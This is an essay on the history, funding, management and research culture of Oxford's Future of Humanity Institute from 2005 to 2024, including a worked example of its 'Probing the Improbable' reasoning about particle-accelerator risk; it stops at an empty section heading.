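# Working culture and research practice at the Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2024

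## The institute, its place in Oxford and the sources for its history

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, including threats to its survival and technologies that might transform it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with enough money for three years, and it ran for nearly nineteen, until the university closed it in April 2024. Its staff came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science, economics and other fields. Bostrom wanted to shield them from ordinary academic pressures so that they could work on questions most departments neglected.

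Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who joined FHI in January 2006 and stayed to the end, wrote its fullest history, the final report *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). According to the report, FHI announced on its first website that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". The staff reworded this many times. At a strategy meeting in 2011 they described FHI as mainly about improving humanity's future, and in 2014 they wondered whether to add "understanding" it. They always meant to improve it through research, though, and Sandberg thinks the goals stayed fairly steady even as the wording changed.

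### Existential risk and effective altruism

FHI is most closely associated with the idea of existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. Because the definition includes lost potential, an inescapable tyranny over everyone's descendants would qualify even if nobody died. A plague that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

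Bostrom set out the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper, before FHI existed. Two FHI researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, later defined it in terms of the expected value of the future, which is roughly the sum of the worth of every way the future could go, each weighted by its probability. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large share of that total. On this view, extinction is bad mostly because of the future it prevents, so even a small probability of extinction can deserve a great deal of attention.

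Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, disliked the way its researchers used the concept of existential risk. She told the journalist Tom Ough, for his book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), that it was a mistake to sort these risks into separate categories such as AI, pandemics and climate change. She would rather look at how actors and institutions raise the level of risk across the whole system. Ough reports that people on FHI's side usually replied that such work is legitimate but unlikely to yield quick results, especially from a small institute.

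Effective altruism, a movement Ord helped to start, uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Ord had read the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that anyone willing to ruin a coat to save a drowning child nearby should also be willing to spend the price of the coat on saving a child far away. He looked for the most cost-effective charities, found that they treated neglected diseases in poor countries, and pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. In 2009 he met Will MacAskill, then a graduate student, who helped him found Giving What We Can, a charity whose members give a tenth of their income. Over the following decade much of the movement came to see protecting the long-run future as the most important cause. This brought its donors' interests closer to FHI's, and it also means that many of the people who have written about FHI since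 it closed belong to one social and financial network.

### Two hosts in one university

The founding money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist who in 2005 gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's fundraising office. According to FHI legend, Bostrom also sat beside Martin at a donors' dinner and won him over. Ough could find only second-hand versions of this story, since Martin died in 2013 and Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner was which.

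Martin's gift created what became the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary body that cut across the university's faculties and colleges. FHI was one of its institutes and was meant to watch for long-term, overarching problems while the others dealt with narrower ones. The School pressed its institutes to explain how their research could make a practical difference, and it helped pay for policy work. Martin took a particular interest in FHI and argued for it when he visited Oxford.

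Administratively, however, FHI belonged to the Faculty, which handled its hiring, contracts and grants. When Sandberg came for his interview in July 2005, Faculty staff assessed him in the Faculty's Ryle Room. FHI's patron wanted unusual interdisciplinary work, while the Faculty's administration was designed for an ordinary philosophy department. In its first years FHI was also on good terms with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which shared its offices and some of its interests.

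The Oxford Martin School funded FHI until 2015, according to its *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). After that, most of the money came from outside Oxford, but FHI still needed the Faculty's administrators to spend it.

### Money and staff

In its early years, FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director. The Martin School provided £1.3m between 2006 and 2012, or about £200,000 a year, and another £1.2m between 2012 and 2014 through a programme on future technology. The reinsurer Amlin paid £0.9m between 2013 and 2016 for research on risk in the insurance industry, and private donors gave £760,000 before 2016. On Sandberg's figures, the main backers supplied a little over £4m in roughly the first decade. His breakdown leaves out some project grants, such as European Union funding for an early study of human enhancement.

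Funding rose sharply after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of advanced AI, became a bestseller in 2014. In 2015 FHI researchers won $1.8m from the first grant round of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, reports that Elon Musk gave £1m for AI research in the same year. This is probably mostly the same money, because Musk's donation reached FHI as part of an international grant programme. The European Research Council added €2m for a project on decisions under uncertainty.

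The largest funder by far was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-making organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended £1,620,452 in general support, mainly so that FHI could build up reserves and hire. Sandberg puts its 2018 award at £13.3m, the largest donation the Faculty had ever received, and writes that "a large part" went unspent.

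That £13.3m was a maximum. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute*, lists the award as "up to" £13,428,434 over three years, of which the funder had committed $12,250,810. The rest depended on successful hiring. In its announcement, the Oxford Martin School mentioned £6m up front, with further funds earmarked for recruiting staff. Some of the "unspent" money may therefore have sat in a university account, and Open Philanthropy may never have paid out some of it. Sandberg gives no figure for either. The maximum works out at about £4.5m a year, more than FHI's main backers had given in its first decade.

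FHI's staff grew with its funding. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 people, plus a changing group of interns, summer fellows and visitors. Sandberg's floor plan of the offices at their most crowded dates from October 2019. The headcount then fell quickly, returning to its 2017 level by June 2022, according to Ough's 2024 magazine article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

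### Chronology

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI within the new Martin School | *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* |
| 2006 | The first researchers start work in Littlegate House, an office building in central Oxford | Sandberg; Ough |
| About 2011 | FHI moves downstairs to larger rooms in the same building | Ough |
| 2017 | Allan Dafoe arrives to set up a programme on AI governance, later FHI's largest team | Sandberg |
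| 2018 | Open Philanthropy makes its largest award; FHI starts the Research Scholars Programme, which gives early-career researchers two years at the institute | Sandberg |
| 2020 | A freeze on hiring and fundraising begins | Sandberg; Ough |
| 2021 | The AI governance team leaves the university and becomes the Centre for the Governance of AI; FHI moves to Trajan House, which it shares with effective altruist nonprofits | Sandberg |
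| 2023 | The university suspends Bostrom while it investigates an email he wrote in 1996; he returns to his duties in August | Ough |
| Late 2023 | The Faculty decides not to renew the remaining staff's contracts | Sandberg |
| 16 April 2024 | The university closes FHI | Sandberg |

Accounts of the freeze differ slightly. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed the Faculty and dated the freeze only to 2020, whereas Ough writes that the university stopped the hiring in late 2020. The freeze was not total. Ough mentions occasional negotiated thaws, and Open Philanthropy's list of grants includes $3,121,861 for FHI's research scholars under 2021.

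### Who is telling the story

Nearly everything public about how FHI worked comes from people who worked there. Sandberg warns that his report is neither unbiased nor complete. He took comments from colleagues, but the perspective is his, and he called the report an epitaph for a place where he had spent eighteen years. The university's research archive lists it under Future of Humanity Institute (2024), with a deposit date of 12 April, four days before the closure. He is most believable when he criticizes FHI, as when he admits that it put too little effort into its relations with the Faculty. His complaints about the Faculty call for more caution, since no one from the Faculty has answered them in public.

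The closing statement, which Ord posted on FHI's website, adds little independent evidence because several of its sentences also appear in Sandberg's report, some almost word for word.

Ough did much more independent reporting. He interviewed Bostrom, Sandberg and several researchers and operations staff (the people who ran FHI's hiring, money, events and offices), and he read Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter from August 2021. His 2024 article and 2025 book chapter rest largely on the same interviews and share many passages, so they count as one source, though the chapter adds some critics, including Cremer. Ough has his own ties to the story. *Asterisk*, the magazine that ran the article, takes money from Open Philanthropy, as the article discloses, and Bostrom hosts the chapter on his personal website. Ough still printed harsh judgements of Bostrom's management. He also sought comment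 from the Faculty and the university. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Faculty in 2018, declined, and the university answered a detailed list of questions with a statement it had already issued.

Former staff also argued with one another on the Effective Altruism Forum, a public discussion site. The sharpest critic there was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a senior administrator at FHI in the first half of the 2010s who then ran a sister institute at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His job at FHI had included dealing with the Faculty, which makes him a valuable witness but also gives him a stake in the view that better administration would have helped. He had left years before the freeze. At least one former colleague replied that he would divide the blame differently, but asked readers to take Ó hÉigeartaigh seriously.

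The university has put out two short statements about the closure, neither of which gives a reason for it. In its statement to Cherwell, it spoke of a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers. In the other, printed in the Oxford Times, a spokesperson said that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on closure after doing so.

### Three explanations

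Bostrom and Sandberg believe the institute's ideas came from the protected freedom they gave unusual people, who had time, few duties and little hierarchy. If they are right, a more orderly FHI would have been duller, and the freedom was worth some friction with Oxford.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that poor management wasted a good position. FHI had a famous university's name, loyal funders and gifted staff, but in his words it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Cotton-Barratt made a similar criticism in a letter he wrote more than two years before the closure, so his view was not shaped by knowing that FHI would close. Both men admired Bostrom as a thinker, but they thought that much of the trouble had nothing to do with intellectual freedom and that FHI could easily have avoided it.

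The remaining explanation is the one Bostrom says the university gave him, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. He also says he asked whether the 1996 email had played a part, and the university told him it had not. Oxford has neither confirmed nor contradicted his account, so Bostrom is the only public source for the closest thing to an official reason for the closure.

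## Daily work: conversation, whiteboards, hiring and loose management

Bostrom's plan for running FHI was to find very able people, remove distractions and let them talk to each other. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter on FHI, Ough (2025) quotes Bostrom comparing the staff to jewels. Bostrom wanted the organisation to let them "do their thing with the smallest possible number of distractions". When recruiting, he looked for general thinking ability, often with knowledge of several fields, and for people willing to work in areas with no settled method. Sandberg similarly says that FHI valued good ideas, intellectual honesty and curiosity about other disciplines, and cared little about credentials, hierarchy or plans.

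Nobody had to teach, and the pressure to publish in the usual academic way, strong at first, fell over time. In the early years members felt they had to produce papers that other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant topics that brought in funding. Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books. Sandberg calls FHI "very prolific" in this period, though he thinks a fair amount of the work may have served the grants more than the mission. The freedom he and Bostrom describe came gradually and depended heavily on donors who asked for little in return.

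### Talk, lunch and whiteboards

FHI held very few planning meetings. Most meetings were for discussing ideas or presenting research, often informally, and a lot of discussion happened outside meetings. At Littlegate House, more than a dozen researchers would squeeze into a kitchen with room for about six to eat vegan lunches from a nearby supermarket. Sandberg often didn't reach his office because someone drew him into a conversation on the way. He told Ough that he would stand with his raincoat still dripping while a colleague explained something.

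Much of this talk took place in the James Martin room, named after the founding donor. When FHI moved to larger offices downstairs, Sandberg insisted on more whiteboards than the single wall they had upstairs. The new boards curved around about 200 degrees of the room, and staff called it the "whiteboard panopticon". They left the more interesting notes up for days or weeks, especially those that several people had written together. The subjects ranged from AI safety, which one researcher briefly and wrongly believed he had solved, to music in a world with more than one dimension of time.

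In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a blog post from the week FHI closed, Sandberg explains why he thought the whiteboards mattered. Meetings, emails and memos keep colleagues informed, but they take time and interrupt work. A big board in a shared room can do some of this without interrupting anyone, and he often learned of new developments by noticing them there. People wipe small boards too soon, but a large one can hold diagrams and calculations from several meetings. A board in a private office mostly helps its owner, while working on a public one invites others to join in. Sandberg found that a quick test calculation would attract colleagues, who at least criticized it and sometimes became long-term collaborators.

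He goes further and treats the boards as literally part of the group's mind, drawing on the extended mind hypothesis, the philosophical view that tools outside the head can form part of a person's thinking. The practical argument doesn't need that claim, but it rests mostly on one enthusiast's memory, and nobody seems to have traced how many papers began at the boards. Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, listed many of FHI's concepts in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum and remarked that much of the terminology came from a whiteboard, but he qualified this with "one imagines".

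This way of working probably had a drawback too. Sandberg suspects that FHI developed a shared model of the world and the future that needed to be challenged more constantly. People who spend their days reading and extending each other's notes seem especially likely to develop a shared model.

Some of the talk was playful. Sandberg and his colleagues once worked out which equations stay true when read from the wrong side of a pane of glass. Operations staff sometimes groaned at the researchers' whimsy, but for Sandberg the mixture of play and serious work was the reason to stay. He also remembers his colleagues as earnest people who did not pretend to be interested in things that bored them or hide their latest obsessions. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician and friend of Sandberg's, visited in 2012 and 2016 and had the impression of a "uniquely powerful and creative research environment".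 His impression is limited evidence, since he was a sympathetic guest who visited only twice, but the institute never employed him.

### Bostrom's working hours

Bostrom worked quite differently. He arrived in the afternoon, made himself a vegetable smoothie in the kitchen and worked in his office into the small hours. The schedule gave him quiet and made it easier to keep in touch with his wife and young son in Montreal, where he spent half of each year. Staff who wanted to talk to him usually had to catch him in the kitchen. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations roles over five years and was at times his executive assistant, told Ough that she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times. A group once walked into the whiteboard room, found Bostrom deep in thought, and quietly left.

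He did discuss ideas with colleagues, and one of them later said that you saw how far he stood out from the other researchers only in discussion. He claimed for himself the same protection he gave everyone else, which is reasonable for a philosopher writing difficult books. But a director has other duties, and FHI had few ways of settling things without him.

Bostrom kept his own score for FHI on a whiteboard, which was the nearest thing the institute had to a performance measure. Colleagues believed that he changed it at night when nobody was around. The number rose slowly over the years and dropped after setbacks. He told Ough, apparently as a joke, that its workings were "shrouded in mystery".

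### Who took part

The salaried researchers came from a mixture of fields. In December 2015, FHI advertised for four postdoctoral researchers, whose backgrounds could include computer science, mathematics, economics, technology policy or philosophy (Conn, *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!*, 2015).

Operations staff took part in the research more than administrators usually do. Sandberg writes that most of the really successful ones joined discussions and helped write papers, and he advises anyone building a similar institute to hire curious people for these jobs. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whom Bostrom counts among the core administrators, was first author, with Ord and Michael Bonsall, of a paper on how often natural hazards could be expected to wipe out humanity. Carrick Flynn, who had a Yale law degree, volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks. Bostrom told Ough that a recruit,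 evidently Flynn, then took a junior administrative job that paid "next to nothing" under the university's salary rules.

In 2018 FHI created two ways for younger people to get involved, one of which was a scholarship for Oxford doctoral students whose work was close to FHI's interests. It attracted students of law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, among other subjects, and FHI encouraged them to contribute to its research.

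The other was the two-year Research Scholars Programme. FHI's job adverts drew many applicants, but staff often found them too narrow and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. The programme was meant to train the kind of person FHI had trouble hiring. Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician with a reputation for spotting talent, led it.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme*, the scheme was for early-career people who would benefit from "deeper engagement with macrostrategic thinking and the freedom to explore". Macrostrategy was FHI's word for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. FHI did not expect all the scholars to become researchers, and thought that understanding research priorities well would also help those who went into grant-making or community-building.

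Ten research scholars finished in the first group, and eight let the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) publish their plans. *Next steps for departing research scholars* lists one who was going to be a research analyst on emerging technology while studying security at Georgetown University, and another who was taking a postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI. A third, Cassidy Nelson, stayed on as acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology team while completing her doctorate. People this able would probably have found good jobs anyway, so these respectable destinations are weak evidence of how much the two years changed them.

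Research associates were looser members of the group, and most of them worked elsewhere. FHI doesn't seem to have published any terms for the role, so the best guide to what it involved is what particular associates did:

- Robin Hanson was an economist in Virginia and an FHI associate until the closure, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, his biography page. The group blog Overcoming Bias, which FHI helped to start in 2006, later became his personal blog.
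- Milan Ćirković, an astrophysicist, edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom and wrote a paper with him and Sandberg on how the fact that we have survived distorts our estimates of past dangers.
- Peter Taylor started the Lighthill Risk Network, which aimed to bring scientific expertise on risk to insurers and other financial firms, in conjunction with FHI's programme on global catastrophic risk.

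An associate could be a co-author, a fellow blogger or a link to an industry, and could apparently keep the title for many years while holding a full-time post on another continent. Associates could also become staff. An old page about FHI on the forum LessWrong lists Ord as a research associate, and he later became one of FHI's senior researchers. Appointing associates was a cheap way for a small institute to get expertise it could not have hired.

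### Short contracts

FHI gave its staff contracts of two or three years. Sandberg defends this by saying that firing someone from the university was "basically impossible", so FHI could hardly have undone a bad permanent appointment. Short contracts let it take a chance on unusual people who might not work out. He estimates that "maybe about 30%" of those hired were offered an extension. He adds that the arrangement selected for people who loved the work rather than careerists.

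The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, commenting when Sandberg's report came out, accepted the use of short contracts for untested junior researchers. But he objected that they also filter out mid-career academics, particularly those with families, who might contribute a great deal but would never give up a tenured job for a temporary one. He pointed out that someone who won't risk an academic career isn't necessarily a careerist in the bad sense.

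I think these two arguments are mostly compatible, since Sandberg's is about how to treat people once they are hired and Chappell's is about who never applies. They conflict over careerism, and there Chappell's argument is stronger, because willingness to accept an insecure job depends on savings, age and dependants as well as on devotion to the subject. The insecurity did not deter everyone, since FHI recruited some established academics, including Dafoe, and a few people stayed for most of its life. But nobody can count the people who read the job advertisement and decided not to apply.

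Sandberg concedes part of this in *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, where he writes that the high turnover "was not great career-wise" and "really bit us once we could not hire". An institute that relies on trying people out needs to keep recruiting, and from 2020 FHI mostly couldn't. If 40 people are on three-year contracts and 30% of them stay on, only 12 are left after three years without new hires. This is only a rough illustration, because FHI's staff did not all start together and it may well have extended more contracts once it could not replace people.

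### The loose structure at 40 people

Working informally suited a small group. A director and three researchers make six pairs who need to keep in touch, while 40 people make 780. A group of 40 can't all stay informed by talking in a kitchen for six and one good room of whiteboards, and someone has to decide who handles what.

FHI adapted somewhat as money came in, letting people create their own subgroups with wide autonomy, such as the biosafety team and a group on population ethics. But Sandberg admits that a growing organisation has to replace its early informality with an internal structure, and that "in my opinion we somewhat failed" to do so. He thinks it is tricky to do this without becoming rigidly bureaucratic or delegating too little. He advises anyone starting another FHI that flexible structure is better than little structure.

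Cotton-Barratt was more specific when he resigned in August 2021. He addressed his letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI staff and some of the institute's allies. Ough describes it as gentle in tone but serious in substance. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was disinclined to put effort into communicating with staff, and put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

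The institute had little hierarchy and researchers had a great deal of freedom over what to think about, but management decisions depended on a director whom staff were reluctant to disturb. Cremer, the former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom's leadership was "autocratic" and that he ignored signs of trouble. She thought his stubbornness was a quality one might want in a philosopher, but not in the head of an institute in a politically difficult position.

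Cotton-Barratt was warmer in 2024, when he told Ough that Bostrom "did a great job building FHI" and that he had written the letter in the hope of helping the institute improve. Bostrom called the letter well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm". He blamed it on a culture of extreme openness among effective altruists, and said it caused an administrative setback once it reached the Faculty. At least in Ough's account, he objected to the letter's circulation but did not answer the charge that he delegated badly. Senior staff discussed having a chief executive take over the management while Bostrom kept control of the research, which suggests that others also saw a problem with his management, but they never made the change.

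### The administrators' hours

In a statement that Sandberg prints in the final report, Bostrom praises the "heroic efforts" of the administrative team. He mentions Snyder-Beattie working through his inbox at weekends and Singh working 21- or 22-hour days for weeks on end. He adds that even FHI's researchers probably didn't fully appreciate the work behind the scenes.

Flynn, who had seen it himself, confirmed that the figure was no exaggeration and wrote that "no one should work this hard." The administrators' sacrifices had terrible consequences for their health, their families and sometimes their careers, and he did not want others to copy them. But he was deeply grateful, because he believed they had kept FHI alive long enough for its ideas to spread. He blamed Oxford for making the sacrifices necessary, and gave the example of one small grant that took him 308 emails to obtain.

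Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed about the hours but not entirely about the cause. He said that the habit of praising people for working "stupidly hard" had contributed to his departure, and that FHI should have been "actually investing in fixing a clearly dysfunctional situation". He accepted that the situation might have been impossible to fix later, when both sides were angry, but he was sure it could have been fixed in his time.

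Their disagreement matters for the case that Bostrom and Sandberg make, because FHI freed its researchers from distractions partly by passing them to administrators. If nearly all of that work came from Oxford's rules, FHI could have spared the administrators only by leaving the university, but if a good part of it came from FHI's own disorganisation, as Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks, they had more work than the researchers' freedom required. Flynn and Ó hÉigeartaigh both did this work, and their agreement that it was excessive is more informative than either's view of who was to blame. After Singh left in June 2022, the Faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

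### The 2019 list and the problem of copying FHI

Staff could see some of these weaknesses before the freeze. An FHI veteran told Ough that staff held a brainstorming session in 2019 about threats to FHI's existence, and put their ideas in a shared online document where colleagues could vote them up or down. Many people suggested administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. Somebody also worried that too much of FHI's research ended up in private documents and so had little effect on the wider world. That concern received 10 votes, and the most popular item received 15. The veteran noted that the list itself also seemed to have stayed private and had little effect.

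The worry about private documents follows from the way FHI worked. Conversation and whiteboards are excellent for the people in the room, but someone has to write up the results for everyone else, and FHI put less pressure on its researchers to publish than most departments do. The votes show that a fair number of insiders thought good work going unread was a serious problem, but they don't measure how much went unread.

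FHI lost its whiteboard room when it moved to Trajan House in 2021. Unopened boxes stood in the new offices for months, senior staff came in less often, and by late 2022 the seminars were tailing off. The pandemic and the hiring freeze came at about the same time as the move, so there is no way to separate their effects from the effect of losing the room.

Some people hope to recreate the culture elsewhere. Sandberg would like the Mimir Centre in Stockholm to become something like FHI for northern Europe, and Ough mentions a proposal for an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley, California. An unnamed member whom Sandberg quotes in the final report thinks that FHI's ideas and intellectual habits can spread, and that its example gave similar work some legitimacy. But the member also thinks the "secret sauce" was rare people and a particular culture, which no management process could supply.

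The short contracts complicate this a little. If FHI offered only about three in ten hires the chance to stay, it often could not tell who the right people were until it had tried them, so at least one part of its structure helped produce the culture. The member was mainly warning that administrators might copy the structure and expect the rest to follow. The member compared this to a "cargo cult", a reference to Pacific islanders who built imitation airstrips in the hope that planes would land with goods.

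## How researchers chose unusual problems and combined disciplines

FHI's members discussed from early on how to set priorities, because able people with few duties can spend years on questions that don't matter. Sandberg compares their attitude to that of the mathematician Richard Hamming, who in a 1986 talk asked scientists what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. In the first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom wrote that the institute pursued "an opportunistic research agenda" and would concentrate on questions that were both open to analysis and where new insights would do most to help humanity navigate its future.

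Members also asked whether anyone else was already doing the work. They wanted to work where an extra researcher would add the most, and accepted that this meant leaving many worthy topics to others or to the future. In 2016, staff wrote on the website that a question had to be critically important and unduly neglected, and that they needed some idea of how to get an answer, or at least a useful insight.

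Researchers put so much effort into choosing projects because they believed that importance is very unevenly distributed, so the best project may be worth many times the second best. Sandberg suggests that it can be worth spending up to half the difference in value between two projects on finding out which is better. For example, if one project is worth 100 and the other 10, choosing at random yields 55 on average. Finding out first yields 100, so the knowledge is worth up to 45, which is half the difference. Ord had found a similarly uneven distribution in global health, where programmes differed so much in cost-effectiveness that a poor choice could easily lose 99% of the possible benefit.

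Neglect is an ambiguous sign, because other people may have left a topic alone after correctly concluding that nobody could make progress on it. Much of FHI's work was therefore exploratory. Researchers checked whether they could make any progress on a topic and produced a few results to attract others to it. This often didn't yield very much. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg compares the work to mining and admits that he and his colleagues often "just marked a likely mining spot" after breaking their tools on the rock.

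### From neglected topic to independent field

Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse. Researchers would notice an overlooked topic, shelter it while they showed that progress was possible, set some research directions and attract bright people. Once the field could sustain itself, they moved on to the next one.

Human enhancement went through most of this cycle. By 2010 FHI had produced papers, books and workshops on improving human cognition, and the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. Enhancement also looked likely to have a small effect over the coming years compared with AI or a global catastrophe, so most of the staff moved on. Whole brain emulation, the idea of copying the structure of a brain into software, grew more slowly. FHI held a workshop on it in 2007 and published a technical roadmap in 2008. Sandberg reports much more activity since then, but the field is still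 fairly small.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) listed four research programmes on a provisional web page from its founding. Two were about human enhancement, and AI appeared only as an example in the programme on future technologies. FHI members had worried about AI for years, but it was not yet a core part of their academic work. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general. The chapter on AI soon grew too large, because the problem of systems far more intelligent than people, especially ones able to improve themselves, was deeper and wider than he had expected.

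Nick Bostrom let the chapter on AI grow into a book, *Superintelligence*. A study group on artificial general intelligence discussed the work in progress, and its members also wrote their own papers. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI and circulated an early manuscript of the book. It hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. The book was published in 2014.

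The group's papers from these years broke the subject into manageable pieces. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined whether people could safely use an "oracle", an AI kept isolated and allowed only to answer questions. Bostrom and Armstrong each defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so nobody should expect a very intelligent system to be kind by default. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams that could trade safety for speed. A summary on the forum LessWrong, *Link Dump Future of Humanity Institute Technical Reports*, highlights the surprising result that teams take the most risks when they know their own capabilities or their rivals', which means that openness about progress can make a race more dangerous in the model.

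By early 2017 the institute again had four research areas, but they were now AI safety, AI strategy, dangerous pathogens and macrostrategy (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017). Human enhancement was no longer one of them. The AI governance team's departure in 2021 fits the comparison of the institute to a greenhouse, although the team left partly to escape Oxford's rules.

Under a rigid plan, Bostrom would presumably have written the book he set out to write, with one chapter on AI, so the book he wrote instead is good evidence for the opportunistic approach. But it is also FHI's most successful project, chosen as an example with hindsight, and FHI was lucky that machine learning advanced so quickly just as the book appeared. Sandberg himself says that for many topics FHI was not the only early actor, and that outside associates often did most of the work of building the field.

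### A worked example: the chance that the argument is wrong

In 2008 physicists were about to start the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, and some people feared it might create something that would destroy the Earth. Sandberg had a whiteboard covered in estimates of how fast a black hole or a lump of exotic matter would swallow a planet from the inside. But the paper he wrote with two FHI colleagues was about the more general question of how far anyone should trust a very small probability.

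Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Readers have to estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely catastrophe would be if it is. The numbers below are illustrative. The second row is the paper's example, and the other rows vary it.

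| Stated risk | Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| Zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

In the second row, the overall risk is a thousand times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. When the stated risk is one in ten, the same possibility makes no practical difference. The problem therefore matters mainly for very unlikely disasters, and an extra one-in-a-million risk is worth worrying about only when the stakes are enormous.

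The three researchers looked well outside philosophy for evidence that one in a thousand was a fair guess. A statistical study of biomedical papers suggested that, if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, staff gave the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2% of the time.

They then divided an argument into its theory, model and calculations, since each can fail separately. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another required metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years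 because the physics of the time did not include radioactivity. If the theory, model and calculations are each 99.9% reliable, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of failing.

### What they concluded about particle accelerators

"Probing the Improbable" considered the chance of error in a safety argument for an older machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. An influential analysis had used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk of the collider producing dangerous "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had even a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

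The safety argument did contain a flaw, which Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had found in 2005, five years after the collider started running. Such arguments rely on the Earth, the Moon and the stars having survived similar collisions, which cosmic rays cause all the time. But nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so survivors would see much the same thing even in a universe where such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect using a model of when planets form, and calculated a risk of less than one in a trillion per year.

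The corrected bound was lower than the original. The episode shows, as Ord and colleagues argue, that experts can miss serious flaws. It also shows that a safety argument can be flawed while the machine is safe, so their case depends heavily on P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, which they admit is the hardest term to estimate.

Ord and colleagues had a better argument to examine for the LHC. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, the survival of very dense stars still ruled out a fast-growing black hole. Ord and colleagues praised this design, in which each argument still applies if the one before it fails.

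They still thought the safety report should not settle the question, and they wanted an interdisciplinary group to do more work on it. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety argument was flawed and disaster followed would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in ten thousand, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and they thought it overconfident to assume this without further argument. They expected the collider to go ahead anyway, and they did not conclude that it was likely to destroy the Earth.

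A physicist could fairly reply that 0.15% is already a very high chance of destroying a planet, and that a mistake in a calculation is no reason to expect such a disaster. "Probing the Improbable" answers a related objection, that by its reasoning nobody could safely drop a pencil. It replies that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. This answers the pencil objection but leaves open how plausible a mechanism must be before the burden of proof shifts.

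Their central point is more secure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study that takes up the same problem, reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an FHI conference. No human argument is anywhere near reliable enough to justify such a figure as an estimate of the total risk. The authors also applied this reasoning to their own method. Even if there were a 90% chance that it was wrong, a reader should still raise the original estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

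### Crucial considerations and rough numbers

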